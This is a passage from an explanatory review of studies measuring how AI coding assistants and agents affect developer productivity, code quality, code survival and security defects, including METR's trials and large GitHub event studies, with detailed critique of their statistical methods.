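Even if the trial had included every task, no single measure of uplift would be correct, because people choose different work once AI makes some tasks faster. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. A document takes one hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer therefore produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day without AI, and 4 of each with it.

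The old mix of work took 8 hours and now takes 4.8, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast at it. The new mix takes 8 hours and would have taken 24 without AI, a factor of 3. Suppose the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, so that each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. Then the gain in value is

$$\frac{\sqrt{4 \times 4}}{\sqrt{4 \times 0.8}} \approx 2.24$$

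The same tool on the same day thus gives a gain of 67%, 124% or 200%. These figures keep that order if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do.

Developers in the second trial told METR that agents had changed the kinds of task they attempted. Their task lists probably fell somewhere between the work they would have done before AI and the work they would now choose freely. The withheld 20-hour jobs are hard to assign to either category. Leaving them out hides a real gain if the developer would have done them anyway, but counting them at 20 hours each would exaggerate the gain if they are worth doing only because AI makes them quick.

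### Measuring without the old trial

METR's February post lists six ways to continue. One is to keep the design but run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps at higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI. However, a few intense days may not resemble ordinary work. This option also gets more expensive as tools improve, because METR has to pay for the extra hours that the no-AI tasks take.

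METR could instead randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks. But volunteers would have to risk doing all their work without AI, which would probably put off even more AI enthusiasts. The estimate would also be noisier, since it would compare different people.

A third possibility is to use the records developers leave as they work. These are plentiful, with Claude Code accounting for around 4% of GitHub commits in early 2026, according to METR. They don't include the same work done without AI, so somebody has to estimate how long it would have taken. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. The researcher, Amy Deng, used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, then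 divided that by the time the staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

Deng treats these factors as a soft upper limit on the true gain. In a test of only 34 cases, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of people's estimates, and usually too high. The transcripts also omit work that people chose to do without AI and include work they would otherwise have skipped. In a small sample, this extra work made up about 47% of one person's estimated no-AI time. The employee with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This suggests that a trial in which people do one task at a time misses some of the gain, though people who run more agents may also take on less valuable tasks.

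Other records also lack this comparison. Epoch AI, a research group, used language models to estimate the human effort behind engineers' output with Codex, and it too calls the implied time saving an upper bound. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is as good and concise as before, Kwa's models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree.

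Questionnaires cost less than trials, and from February to April 2026 METR (2026) used one to survey 349 technical workers. They reported a median speed gain of 3 times, but a median gain in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. They also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.3 times in March 2025. METR's first trial was under way that month and measured a slowdown, though among different people. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in the first trial had judged their own speed.

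Very large self-reported gains are especially doubtful. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and it is confident that both overstated the gain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also estimated the pace of AI progress, which is a different measure from developer speed. Its best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about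 twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible.

Evaluations need no volunteers because they give tasks to agents alone. They show what an agent can do, but not how much time it saves a person, and automatic scoring can overstate the agent's ability. According to its *Notes*, METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real open-source issues.

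The remaining option is to give everyone the same task, as the Copilot trial with freelancers did in 2022. Participants then can't withhold the work that suits AI, but the result depends heavily on which task the researchers choose. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Both groups had AI, which removes the main reason to refuse to take part. However, the 1.8 measures only the gain from the older model to the newer one on a single optimization task, so it isn't comparable with the 1.22 or 1.04 from the second trial,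 which compared working with AI to working without it.

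## Output, complexity and defects in projects that adopted agents

METR's trials needed developers who were willing to work without AI. Researchers can avoid this requirement by following whole projects before and after they adopt agents. They can also detect problems that a timed task misses, such as code that slows down the next person who changes it. However, projects choose whether to adopt agents, so these studies depend on finding similar projects that did not adopt them for comparison.

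### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?*) studied 806 GitHub projects containing files of standing instructions for Cursor, and treated the date the first such file appeared as the date of adoption. Each project had at least 10 stars, which users give to projects they like, and the median project had three contributors. The files show that somebody set Cursor up, but not how many people used it or for how long.

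Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. Cursor released its agent in November 2024, so the earliest adopters started with an older feature that could edit several files. Results were similar for projects that adopted Cursor before and after the release.

The researchers matched each adopter with up to three projects that had no Cursor files, used the same main programming language and had similar activity. To limit activity bias, they matched on trends over the previous six months as well as on totals. The match met the usual statistical standard, but the Cursor projects still had about four times as many pull requests on average before adoption as the comparison projects.

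The researchers then used only the months without Cursor to build a model that predicts what each adopter would have done without it:

$$\hat Y_{it}(0) = \mu_i + \lambda_t + \Gamma' Z_{it}$$

Y is the logarithm of an outcome, such as lines added, for project *i* in month *t*. μ captures lasting differences between projects, λ captures anything that affected all projects in the same month, and Z contains the project's size, age, contributors, stars and new issues. The effect of Cursor is the actual outcome minus the prediction, averaged over the months after adoption.

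Output rose sharply after adoption, then fell back. In the first month, projects made 55% more commits than predicted and added roughly three to five times as many lines. The gain in commits fell to about 14% in the second month. After that, neither measure was significantly above the prediction. Over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by 29% on average and commits by 3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

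The changes in quality lasted longer. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% on average and complexity by 42%, and neither increase faded over the next six months. SonarQube, which produces the warnings, checks source code against a list of rules without running it. A warning can mean anything from a security hole to a badly named variable, and some are false alarms. The complexity score estimates how hard code is to follow. It adds a point for each loop or condition and extra points for nesting, so a loop with a condition inside it scores 3, while a loop followed by a condition scores 2.

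Most of the extra warnings were minor. In a sample of 195,010 warnings, the largest increases were in naming, leftovers (such as unused variables), complexity and style. New warnings about logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7 per project per month, and those about security from 1.8 to 3.8. This part of the study has no comparison group, so some of the increase might have happened without Cursor.

Both scores are totals for the whole project, so they tend to rise as it grows. In a second model, which adjusts for the project's size, its recent output and its score in the previous month, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. He et al. conclude that many of the extra warnings came with having more code. This is plausible, but the main model also adjusts for size, so growth may not explain the whole difference between the two models' results. The 9% could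 also understate the lasting effect, because Cursor may already have raised the previous month's score.

A bigger problem is that the decline in quality depends on the statistical method. The researchers also estimated the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averaged the results. With this method, the estimates are 10% lower for warnings and 4% lower for complexity, and neither change is statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the monthly groups are too small for this method to detect a real effect. But the 95% interval for complexity, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from 23% lower to 20% higher. This excludes the main estimate of a 42% increase, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The early jump in output appears with every method they tried, so it is much better established than the lasting rise in complexity.

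### Complexity as a drag on later work

Developers call the future cost of messy or complicated code "technical debt". In the laboratory trial by Borg and colleagues, AI-assisted code was not clearly slower to extend, but that trial covered one small feature. He and colleagues instead related the lines each project added in a month to its complexity in the month before, holding its size constant. They estimate a coefficient of −0.718 between the logarithms, so multiplying complexity by *k* multiplies the next month's output by

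$$k^{-0.718}$$

Doubling a project's complexity would therefore cut the lines it adds by 39%, since 2<sup>−0.718</sup> is 0.61. By the same calculation, doubling its warnings would cut added lines by 33%. The paper's text gives 64.5% and 50.3%, but these figures don't follow from its published coefficients. The 42% rise in complexity after adopting Cursor would cut added lines by about 22%.

That effect is substantial, but it is too small to explain why the gain disappeared after two months. In the same model, Cursor multiplies lines added by about 2.8, so complexity would have to rise to more than four times its original level to cancel the gain. The researchers think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files. This fits the researchers' explanation, but developers may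 also be more likely to edit those files when a project is busy.

Lines added are also a poor measure of the harm complexity does. A team that spends a month simplifying its code will add few lines, so its useful work would look like a slowdown.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) examined whether repair work increased as agents wrote more of a project's code. It followed 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. When agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was a fix were 8% higher, and 9% higher for commits by humans. The effect is small, since 8% higher odds would raise the share of commits that are fixes from 20% to about 21%. The model adjusts for each project's usual rate of fixes and its number of commits, but the paper describes no adjustment for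 the calendar month. If fixes became more common everywhere during the year for some other reason, the estimated effect of agents could include that increase, because their share was growing too.

### Projects new to AI and projects with AI editors

The comparison projects in the Cursor study may have used other AI tools, so the study doesn't show how much agents add for a team that already has AI. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) addressed this by separating adopters that already used an AI code editor from those that didn't. They dated adoption from a project's first agent-made pull request and required at least ten such pull requests. No trace of an AI code editor appeared at any time in 401 of the adopters, while another 117 already had configuration files for Copilot, Cursor or Windsurf. The data run from January 2024 to November 2025. The method is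 nearly the same as in the Cursor study, which all three researchers also worked on.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor adopters | Agent adopters new to AI | Agent adopters with an AI editor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commits | +3% (not significant) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

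Projects new to AI roughly doubled their commits in the month they adopted an agent. The gain then shrank, but six months later they were still adding at least 49% more lines of code than predicted. Projects already using an AI editor made 16% to 28% more commits than predicted for about three months after adopting an agent, but by the sixth month they were 35% below the prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns, with most of the available gain already delivered by AI editors. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. But the estimate for the projects with editors is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 14% fewer commits to 23% more, so agents could have brought those projects a moderate gain.

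The two groups also differ in size, which could produce much of the same pattern. The median project with an AI editor had 740 pull requests, 37 of them (around 5%) from agents. The median project new to AI had 122, with 28 (23%) from agents. Agents contributed a similar amount of work in both groups, so even if every agent pull request were equally useful, the percentage gain would be much smaller in the larger projects.

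The labels are also approximate. A developer who pastes code from a chatbot leaves no configuration file, so some projects labelled "new to AI" had already used it. Cursor also included an interactive agent for much of this period, so for some projects that already used AI editors, the comparison is between two kinds of agent. The result is therefore weak evidence about moving from inline completion to agents, though it suggests that gains from successive tools aren't additive.

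Complexity rose in both groups, even where output did not. But in the projects with AI editors, complexity was already significantly above the prediction two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the 43% increase. This group also had only 73 comparison projects.

### Reverts and follow-up edits

Whole-project totals can't show whether an agent's changes are worse than a person's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 individual pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from humans. All date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the results describe agents that are now well over a year old. Kraishan checked whether each merged change was reverted, meaning undone by a later commit, within 90 days.

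Agent pull requests were not generally reverted more often than human ones. The revert rate was 11.5% for human pull requests, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin, Cognition's autonomous agent. Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) did not differ significantly from humans. The combined rate for the agents was about 8%, but this mostly reflects Codex, which supplied three-quarters of the merged agent pull requests.

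These gaps may partly reflect differences between projects. Only 9,750 of the agent pull requests came from projects that also had human ones in the sample, but the revert rate for Codex alone is based on 17,756, so thousands of Codex pull requests have no human ones from the same project to compare with. The method also looks for revert messages in later commits to the file that a pull request changed most, so it may count reverts of other changes to that file. That could explain why the human rate is as high as 11.5%.

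Churn, the amount of rework that code needs soon after someone writes it, has no single definition. Kraishan counted follow-up commits to the most-changed file and divided them by the size of the original change. By this measure, Claude Code had the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines against 5.3 for humans. But its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans, so one follow-up commit would count as 0.2 per 100 lines for a typical Claude Code change and 1.9 for a typical human one. The difference in the raw number of follow-up commits was negligible.

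A project's revert rate can stay normal while its warnings and complexity rise. If agents increase a project's merged pull requests from 100 to 200 a month, and reverts rise from 10 to 20, the revert rate is still 10%, but the project has twice as much new code to maintain. Reverts also depend on someone noticing a problem. Code that works but is hard to follow raises the complexity score immediately, but may not cause trouble until someone needs to change it a year later.

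### How long agent-written code lasts

Survival studies track whether developers later change or delete the lines that an agent added. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,560 commits for each of five agents and for humans, from merged pull requests dating from June to August 2025. After three days, one week and three weeks, human commits were more likely than any agent's to have all their added lines intact.

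The differences were small, with effect sizes from −0.05 to −0.14. A value of −0.14 means that, in random pairs of one agent commit and one human commit, the human commit survives better 14 percentage points more often than the agent commit does.

Counting only fully intact commits also lowers the measured survival of large changes. If each line independently had a 1% chance of changing, a 60-line change, the median for human pull requests in the sample, would survive whole 55% of the time, and a 376-line change, the median for Claude Code, only 2% of the time. Codex's changes were about as small as the humans' and still survived less often, so size isn't the whole explanation. Some of the lost lines may also be corrections that a reviewer asked for, because Popescu and colleagues followed the first commit in each pull request, which comes before review.

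Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, started from the merge instead and compared agent and human lines within the same 215 projects. They followed 648,959 lines until the end of 2025 with the model

$$h_r(t) = h_{0,r}(t)\, e^{\beta_1 \text{Agent} + \beta_2 \log(1+\text{lines}) + \beta_3 \log(1+\text{files})}$$

Here *h* is the rate at which developers change surviving lines in project *r*, *t* days after the merge. Each project has its own baseline, h<sub>0,r</sub>, and the last two terms adjust for the size of the pull request. The hazard ratio, e<sup>β₁</sup>, was 0.83, so developers changed agent lines at a 17% lower rate than human ones. The rates did not differ in the first two weeks.

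This result gives every pull request equal weight. When every line counts equally instead, the ratio is 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, because a few huge pull requests dominate. One of them contains 42% of all the lines Devin added. Either weighting is valid, but readers need to know whether a survival figure describes a typical pull request or a typical line.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same team (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how far such choices affect the answer by analyzing their data in 88 ways and re-running approximate versions of five published studies. One problem is that lines in the same project change together, for example when somebody reformats a whole folder. If researchers treat these lines as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects show developers changing Devin's code sooner than human code, but only 3 do if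 they account for this clustering, about as many as chance would produce.

The table below combines Kraishan's revert rates with two survival measures from this reanalysis. A ratio below 1 in the last column means developers changed the agent's lines more slowly than human lines in the same projects.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days | Lines unchanged after three weeks | Hazard ratio within projects (95% interval) |
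| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 96.1% | 0.65 (0.46 to 0.95) |
| Codex | 6.1% | 93.2% | 0.83 (0.47 to 1.22) |
| Human | 11.5% | 91.7% | 1 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 88.6% | 1.06 (0.41 to 2.08) |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 81.8% | 0.93 (0.14 to 1.95) |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 77.2% | 0.38 (0.15 to 3.70) |

Cursor's lines lasted the shortest time when the researchers pooled all projects, but its ratio within projects is the lowest, with an interval so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative. Only Copilot differs significantly from humans within projects. Kraishan's differences in churn also disappear in comparisons within projects. So the evidence for large differences between agents is weaker than the separate revert and survival rates suggest, and there is little sign that developers generally discard agent code soon after merging it.

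Developers may leave code unchanged because it works, because nobody uses it, or because they don't understand it well enough to change it, so code that survives a long time isn't necessarily good.

### Bug fixes and security defects

The reason for a change is a better indicator of quality than its timing. In their newer data, Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how fast developers changed agent and human lines overall, but bug fixes changed agent lines at a 49% higher rate than human lines (95% interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

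This result depends on which commits are counted as bug fixes. Xia and Miller classified commits using rules based on file types and words in the commit message, with a language model for unclear cases. When Rahman and colleagues ran a similar analysis on their own data, agent lines had a 32% lower rate of fixes with keyword labels and a 37% higher rate with language-model labels. Neither difference was statistically significant. The lower figure is weak evidence because their keyword rules often disagreed with human judgment, while Xia and Miller's classifier matched a human's labels almost perfectly on 100 commits. The language-model figure is close to Xia and Miller's, which makes a moderate rise in bug fixes plausible but not certain.

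It is also unclear how much of the repair work people do. Rahman and colleagues found that humans made 88% of the commits that later changed agent code. In Xia and Miller's data, which run five months later, agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent lines. The first figure is a share of commits and the second is a share of lines, so both can be true if agents make fewer but larger repairs.

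To measure security, Xia and Miller ran an automatic scanner on the code before and after each commit. Agent commits introduced 14% more security warnings per line than human commits, and 51% more high-severity warnings (95% interval 33% to 70%). They also introduced 15% more serious known vulnerabilities through outside packages (dependencies) per changed line in the files that list those packages.

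In Kraishan's earlier data, by contrast, only 2.9% of agent pull requests contained a suspicious security pattern, compared with 4.6% of human ones, mainly because agents less often wrote passwords and other credentials directly into the code. But this search covered only eight types of weakness. Codex also wrote 59% of the agent pull requests, and the rate for Claude Code was 9.5%, partly because its changes were much larger, so a different mix of agents could explain some of the conflict with Xia and Miller's result. Xia and Miller's scanner had broader coverage and their data are newer, which makes their result the better guide to agents in early 2026. Neither method confirms that an attacker could exploit what it flags.

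Agents can introduce weaknesses even when the task concerns security. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi and Turzo (2026) found 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 by agents. The recurring flaws included injection, which lets an attacker's input run as a command; path traversal, which gives access to files outside the intended folder; and inefficient text-matching patterns, which an attacker can use to make a program hang.

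## Three kinds of tool compared by one method, 2022 to 2025

The Copilot trials covered completion, and the studies of whole projects covered Cursor and agents, so comparing their results can't show whether gains grew from one kind of tool to the next. Demirer and colleagues ran the same event study on completion, interactive agents and autonomous agents, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. By weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, completion had raised weekly commits by 36% and interactive agents by 109%. Autonomous agents had added commits equal to another 34% of developers' earlier output. The gains in published releases were much smaller.

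The paper came out on 27 May 2026, and its headline figures appear to be unchanged. Eastwood's later account for MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, gives the same cumulative gains of 40%, 140% and 180%.

### A different trace for each tool

No single source records who uses which tool, so the researchers looked for a different sign of adoption in each case.

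| Tool | Sign of adoption | Adoption dates | Adopters in the commit analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot completion | Start of a subscription, from Microsoft's records | June–December 2022 | 14,026 |
| Copilot's interactive agent | First use, from Microsoft's records | May–November 2025 | 5,186 |
| Claude Code | First commit to a CLAUDE.md file | February–December 2025 | 17,346 |
| Codex | First pull request from a branch whose name starts with "codex/" | May–December 2025 | 41,139 |
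| Copilot's autonomous agent | First pull request opened by the agent's account | May–December 2025 | 57,377 |

CLAUDE.md files contain standing instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of a session. Copilot's autonomous agent opens pull requests under its own name, so the researchers had to work out who had requested each one. They relied on the named co-authors in 65% of cases and on the requested reviewers or assignees in the rest.

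A search for only one kind of trace, such as commits or pull requests, would have missed most users of some tools. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of agent activity on GitHub, links Codex to 814,522 pull requests but only 843 commits, and Claude Code to 850,157 commits but 5,137 pull requests. Configuration files such as CLAUDE.md reveal a third group of users, whose agents leave no trace in commits or pull requests.

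Demirer and colleagues included only adopters who had made a commit at least 11 weeks before adoption, to exclude the many people who open a GitHub account just to try a tool.

The interactive estimate pools adopters of Claude Code and Copilot's interactive agent with adopters of both autonomous products, so 81% of the adoptions in it come from people whom the researchers identified through an autonomous agent. For these people, the method counts any rise in commits outside the agent's pull requests as an effect of interactive agents. Microsoft's records offer some support for this, since people who adopted Copilot's autonomous agent also began using interactive agents about five times as much. But an autonomous agent could raise a developer's own output indirectly, for example by freeing time for other work, and the method would attribute that gain to interactive agents.

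### Comparison developers from the year before

The researchers compared each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. Among the eligible developers, they chose the one whose total commits over the previous 11 weeks were closest to the adopter's, and they used each developer only once per tool. For the two tools they identified from Microsoft's records, they matched by week instead of by date and required both a commit and a pull request.

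Going back a year keeps hidden AI users out of the comparison group. It also avoids a bias in the other direction. Developers who really had avoided AI by 2025 might have been less engaged than adopters in other ways, so comparing adopters with them could make the tools look more effective than they are. Using the same calendar week cancels out holidays and other seasonal patterns.

A steady difference in output between the two years doesn't affect the estimate, because the method compares each developer with their own previous 11 weeks. Growth that occurred only in the later year could distort the estimate for completion, however. For the 2022 adopters, weeks 21 to 30 fall between mid-November 2022 and early February 2023, when the analysis stops, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November. The 36% may include some help from ChatGPT, which the comparison developers of a year earlier didn't have.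 There is no sign of a large effect, though, since output among the earliest Copilot adopters did not rise again that winter.

Another mismatch is that every comparison developer had been active on GitHub since before 2020, while users of Codex and Copilot's autonomous agent could be newer, and newer developers' output may grow faster even without these tools. This mismatch is less likely to explain Claude Code's gain, the largest, because the researchers looked for CLAUDE.md files only in projects owned by developers active since before 2020. But they counted anyone who had edited such a file as an adopter, so some Claude Code adopters could be newer too.

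### The rise in commits

| Change in weekly commits | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Completion** (Copilot) | +61% | +40% | +36% |
| **Interactive agents, pooled** | +115% | +90% | +109% |
| Claude Code | +186% | +140% | +199% |
| Codex | +107% | +74% | +94% |
| Copilot | +107% | +51% | +43% |
| **Autonomous agents, pooled** | +85% | +44% | +34% |
| Codex | +135% | +51% | +31% |
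| Copilot | +53% | +37% | +42% |

The total gain grew as developers added each kind of tool, but autonomous agents, the last to be added, contributed less than a third of the increase in commits that interactive agents did, relative to earlier output. Their 34% increase is about the same as the 36% from completion, and the difference is well within the noise.

Weeks 21 to 30 are the best guide because they exclude the large burst of activity at adoption. In the first week, commits rose by 87% for completion and 259% for interactive agents, while autonomous agents added 554% of baseline. Some of this was probably developers experimenting with a new tool.

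Relying on later weeks leaves fewer developers in the estimate. For most of the agents, the analysis ends on 2 February 2026, so only developers who adopted by about 8 September 2025 reach week 21. Early adopters may be keener or more skilled than those who follow. Late adoption probably also explains why the pooled autonomous estimate is much closer to Codex's 31% than to Copilot's 42%. More people adopted Copilot's agent, but most did so too late to contribute to the later weeks.

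Developers who stopped committing altogether also drop out of the data after their last active week instead of counting as zeros. The rule applies to both groups, but it means the estimates describe people who kept coding in public.

Measured gains differ as much between products as between kinds of tool. Claude Code's gain is more than four times that of Copilot's interactive agent, but the difference may partly reflect which users were sampled. Claude Code users work in the terminal and may be more experienced, and everyone in the Claude Code sample had written or edited an instruction file. The Copilot sample excludes anyone who ever used Copilot's autonomous agent, which probably removes many of the keenest users. Demirer and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of a tool from the effect of who chose it.

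### What autonomous agents added

Unlike the other two estimates, the 34% for autonomous agents has no comparison group. Agent commits are zero before adoption by definition, so the researchers counted them afterwards and divided by the developer's earlier output, which means the result can't be negative. If a developer gives an agent a job they would otherwise have done by hand, the agent's commits count as a gain, and the drop in the developer's own commits lowers the interactive estimate.

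Adding the two parts for the same people solves this problem. Codex users made 94% more commits outside the agent's pull requests, and the agent added 31%, for a total of 125%. For users of Copilot's autonomous agent, the parts were 83% and 42%, also a total of 125%. These totals are more reliable than the division between interactive and autonomous agents, though they still depend on the year-earlier comparison. Users of both autonomous agents gained less than Claude Code users, whose gain was 199%.

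The division may also understate the gains from autonomous agents. Many teams use "squash merging", which replaces all the commits in a pull request with a single new one. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* gives this as the reason so few commits are labelled as Codex's. Demirer and colleagues identify Codex commits by matching their identifiers to those in Codex's pull requests, but a squashed commit has a new identifier. Unless they made a correction that the paper doesn't describe, they counted squashed Codex work as the developer's own, and so as a gain from interactive agents.

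Copilot's 42%, by contrast, would be too high if the count includes rejected work. The appendix describes collecting every commit in the pull requests that Copilot's agent opened, and doesn't mention checking whether anyone merged them. Elsewhere, however, the paper says that it covers only projects' main branches, which would exclude rejected work.

### How the total reaches 180%

The headline figure of 180% is the rounded sum of the three pooled estimates (36% + 109% + 34% = 179%). But the researchers didn't measure the output of any one group of developers as it went from no AI to all three tools. The 36% comes from people who bought Copilot in 2022, and the other two figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

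The 2022 adopters averaged about 18 commits a week before adoption, and the 2025 adopters averaged fewer than 6. The difference is partly because the researchers required completion users to have opened a pull request in the week they subscribed, which selected more active people.

Adding the percentages also assumes that they share a starting point. If all the 2025 adopters were already using completion, their earlier output included its benefit, and the gains should multiply:

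$$1.36 \times (1 + 1.09 + 0.34) \approx 3.30$$

Their output would then be 230% higher than without AI. If none of them had used completion, the 109% might already include completion's contribution as part of the newer tools, and adding another 36% would count it twice. The total would then be 143%. The true figure is probably between 143% and 230%. The 180% falls in that range, but it is a convenient sum and not a measured effect. It also leaves out chat, which many of the 2025 adopters must have been using before they tried an agent.

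### Large percentages from less active developers

Because the estimates average each developer's own percentage change, someone who makes one commit a week counts as much as someone who makes a hundred. In the paper's two-person example, combined output rises by 11%, but the average gain is 55%. The results by earlier activity show that this equal weighting also matters in practice. The figures in brackets are average weekly commits before adoption.

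| Activity before adoption | Completion | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least active quarter | +85% (0.9) | +217% (0.4) | +105% (0.3) |
| Second quarter | +26% (3.3) | +113% (1.5) | +35% (1.4) |
| Third quarter | +21% (7.8) | +79% (4.2) | +17% (4.0) |
| Most active quarter | +21% (24.4) | +62% (20.7) | +7% (20.2) |

The three gains add up to 90% for the most active quarter, half the headline total. Weighting each quarter by its earlier output better approximates the change in combined output, and gives gains of about 23% for completion, 70% for interactive agents and 11% for autonomous agents.

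The table also compares the tools among developers with similar activity. Those who made three or four commits a week gained 26% from completion and 79% from interactive agents, while those who made 20 or more gained 21% and 62%. Interactive agents had about three times the effect of completion in both groups, so their larger percentage gains aren't just a result of the 2025 adopters being less active. Differences in skill or enthusiasm between the adopters could still explain part of the increase.

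Even the 70% is probably too high for combined output. In a second analysis of interactive agents, the researchers grouped developers into tenths by activity, estimated the extra commits in each tenth and divided that estimate by the group's average output. The most active tenth gained 12%, and the next two gained 25% and 36%. All three are far below the 62% that the main method gives for the most active quarter, presumably because that method also gives extra weight to the less active people within the quarter.

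At the other extreme, the least active tenth gained 1,285%. Someone with a single commit in the 11 weeks before adoption has a baseline of 0.09 a week, so one commit in a later week counts as 11 times their normal output. Demirer and colleagues re-estimated the baseline over 52 weeks and found that this noise had little effect on their main result. Excluding the top and bottom tenths, the average gain is 102% to 119%, depending on the weighting, which they point out is close to the headline 109%. A simple average of all ten is 225%. The two middle tenths gained 91% and 66%, so a typical adopter gained less than the headline figure suggests.

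Counting extra commits instead of percentages changes the comparison between tools much more. In an appendix chart that follows developers for about 24 weeks, completion adds 3.5 commits a week, Claude Code 4.1, interactive use of Codex 1.6 and Copilot's interactive agent 1.2. These counts show no clear typical increase from completion to interactive agents, because the 2022 adopters started from about three times as many commits. The researchers trust these estimates less, since a few very active people can shift them a lot. Still, the claim that gains grew is about percentages and doesn't mean that each agent user added more work than each completion user had.

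### Bursts of activity at adoption

The comparisons with GitHub Pro and Docker, two products without AI, test whether people adopt tools when they are already getting busier. Docker's long-run effect of 23% is the most useful check on the Claude Code estimate, because the researchers identified adoption of both tools by the first appearance of a particular file in a project. Even if the whole 23% were bias, most of Claude Code's 199% would remain. Subtracting the same 23 points from the pooled interactive estimate leaves 86%.

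The Docker figure may overstate the bias. These developers adopted Docker in 2025, and the comparison group comes from 2024, so some of the 23% may reflect AI tools they began using at the same time, possibly including an agent that wrote the Docker file.

Completion does less well in these tests. Subtracting Docker's 23% from completion's 36% would leave only 13%, but GitHub Pro is a closer match because its users also bought a subscription in 2022. The researchers conclude that GitHub Pro has no long-run effect, but their estimate is a 14% rise, based on only 1,183 adopters. The 95% interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from 7% fewer commits to 36% more. The GitHub Pro comparison therefore can't rule out that much of completion's 36% is activity bias.

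The company trials of Copilot are better evidence that completion had some effect, because they assigned access at random. Cui and colleagues estimated a gain of 26%, which Demirer and colleagues cite as support for their method. But the trials counted pull requests, and the event study's estimate for pull requests is only 11%. The trials' interval, from 6% to 46%, includes both 11% and 36%, so the results are consistent, but the interval is too wide for this to be strong support for the method.

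Neither product provides a proper test of autonomous agents, because the estimate for agents has no comparison group. The agents' contribution fell from 85% of baseline in the first ten weeks to 34% in weeks 21 to 30, as would be expected if people first experiment with an agent and then use it more selectively. The interactive effect fell and then rose again, a pattern that a simple burst of activity would not produce. The researchers attribute this mainly to better models.

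### Public code and Microsoft's role

The study measures output only in public projects, while most commercial software is private. To see how much this missed, the researchers checked GitHub's internal records of autonomous agent use for November 2025. Their method had identified only 24% of users, because the rest used the agents entirely in private projects. The identified users did 73% of their agent activity in public projects.

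The second figure suggests that the study captures most of what its adopters did with autonomous agents, but it doesn't show that the other three-quarters of users had similar gains. The check also doesn't cover completion or interactive agents. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that Fiona Chen and James Stratton found in company data that commits rose by 20% after more than 700 firms introduced agents. That figure includes employees who didn't use agents, so it should be lower than an estimate for adopters, but it is also a reason not to apply the 109% to a company's total output.

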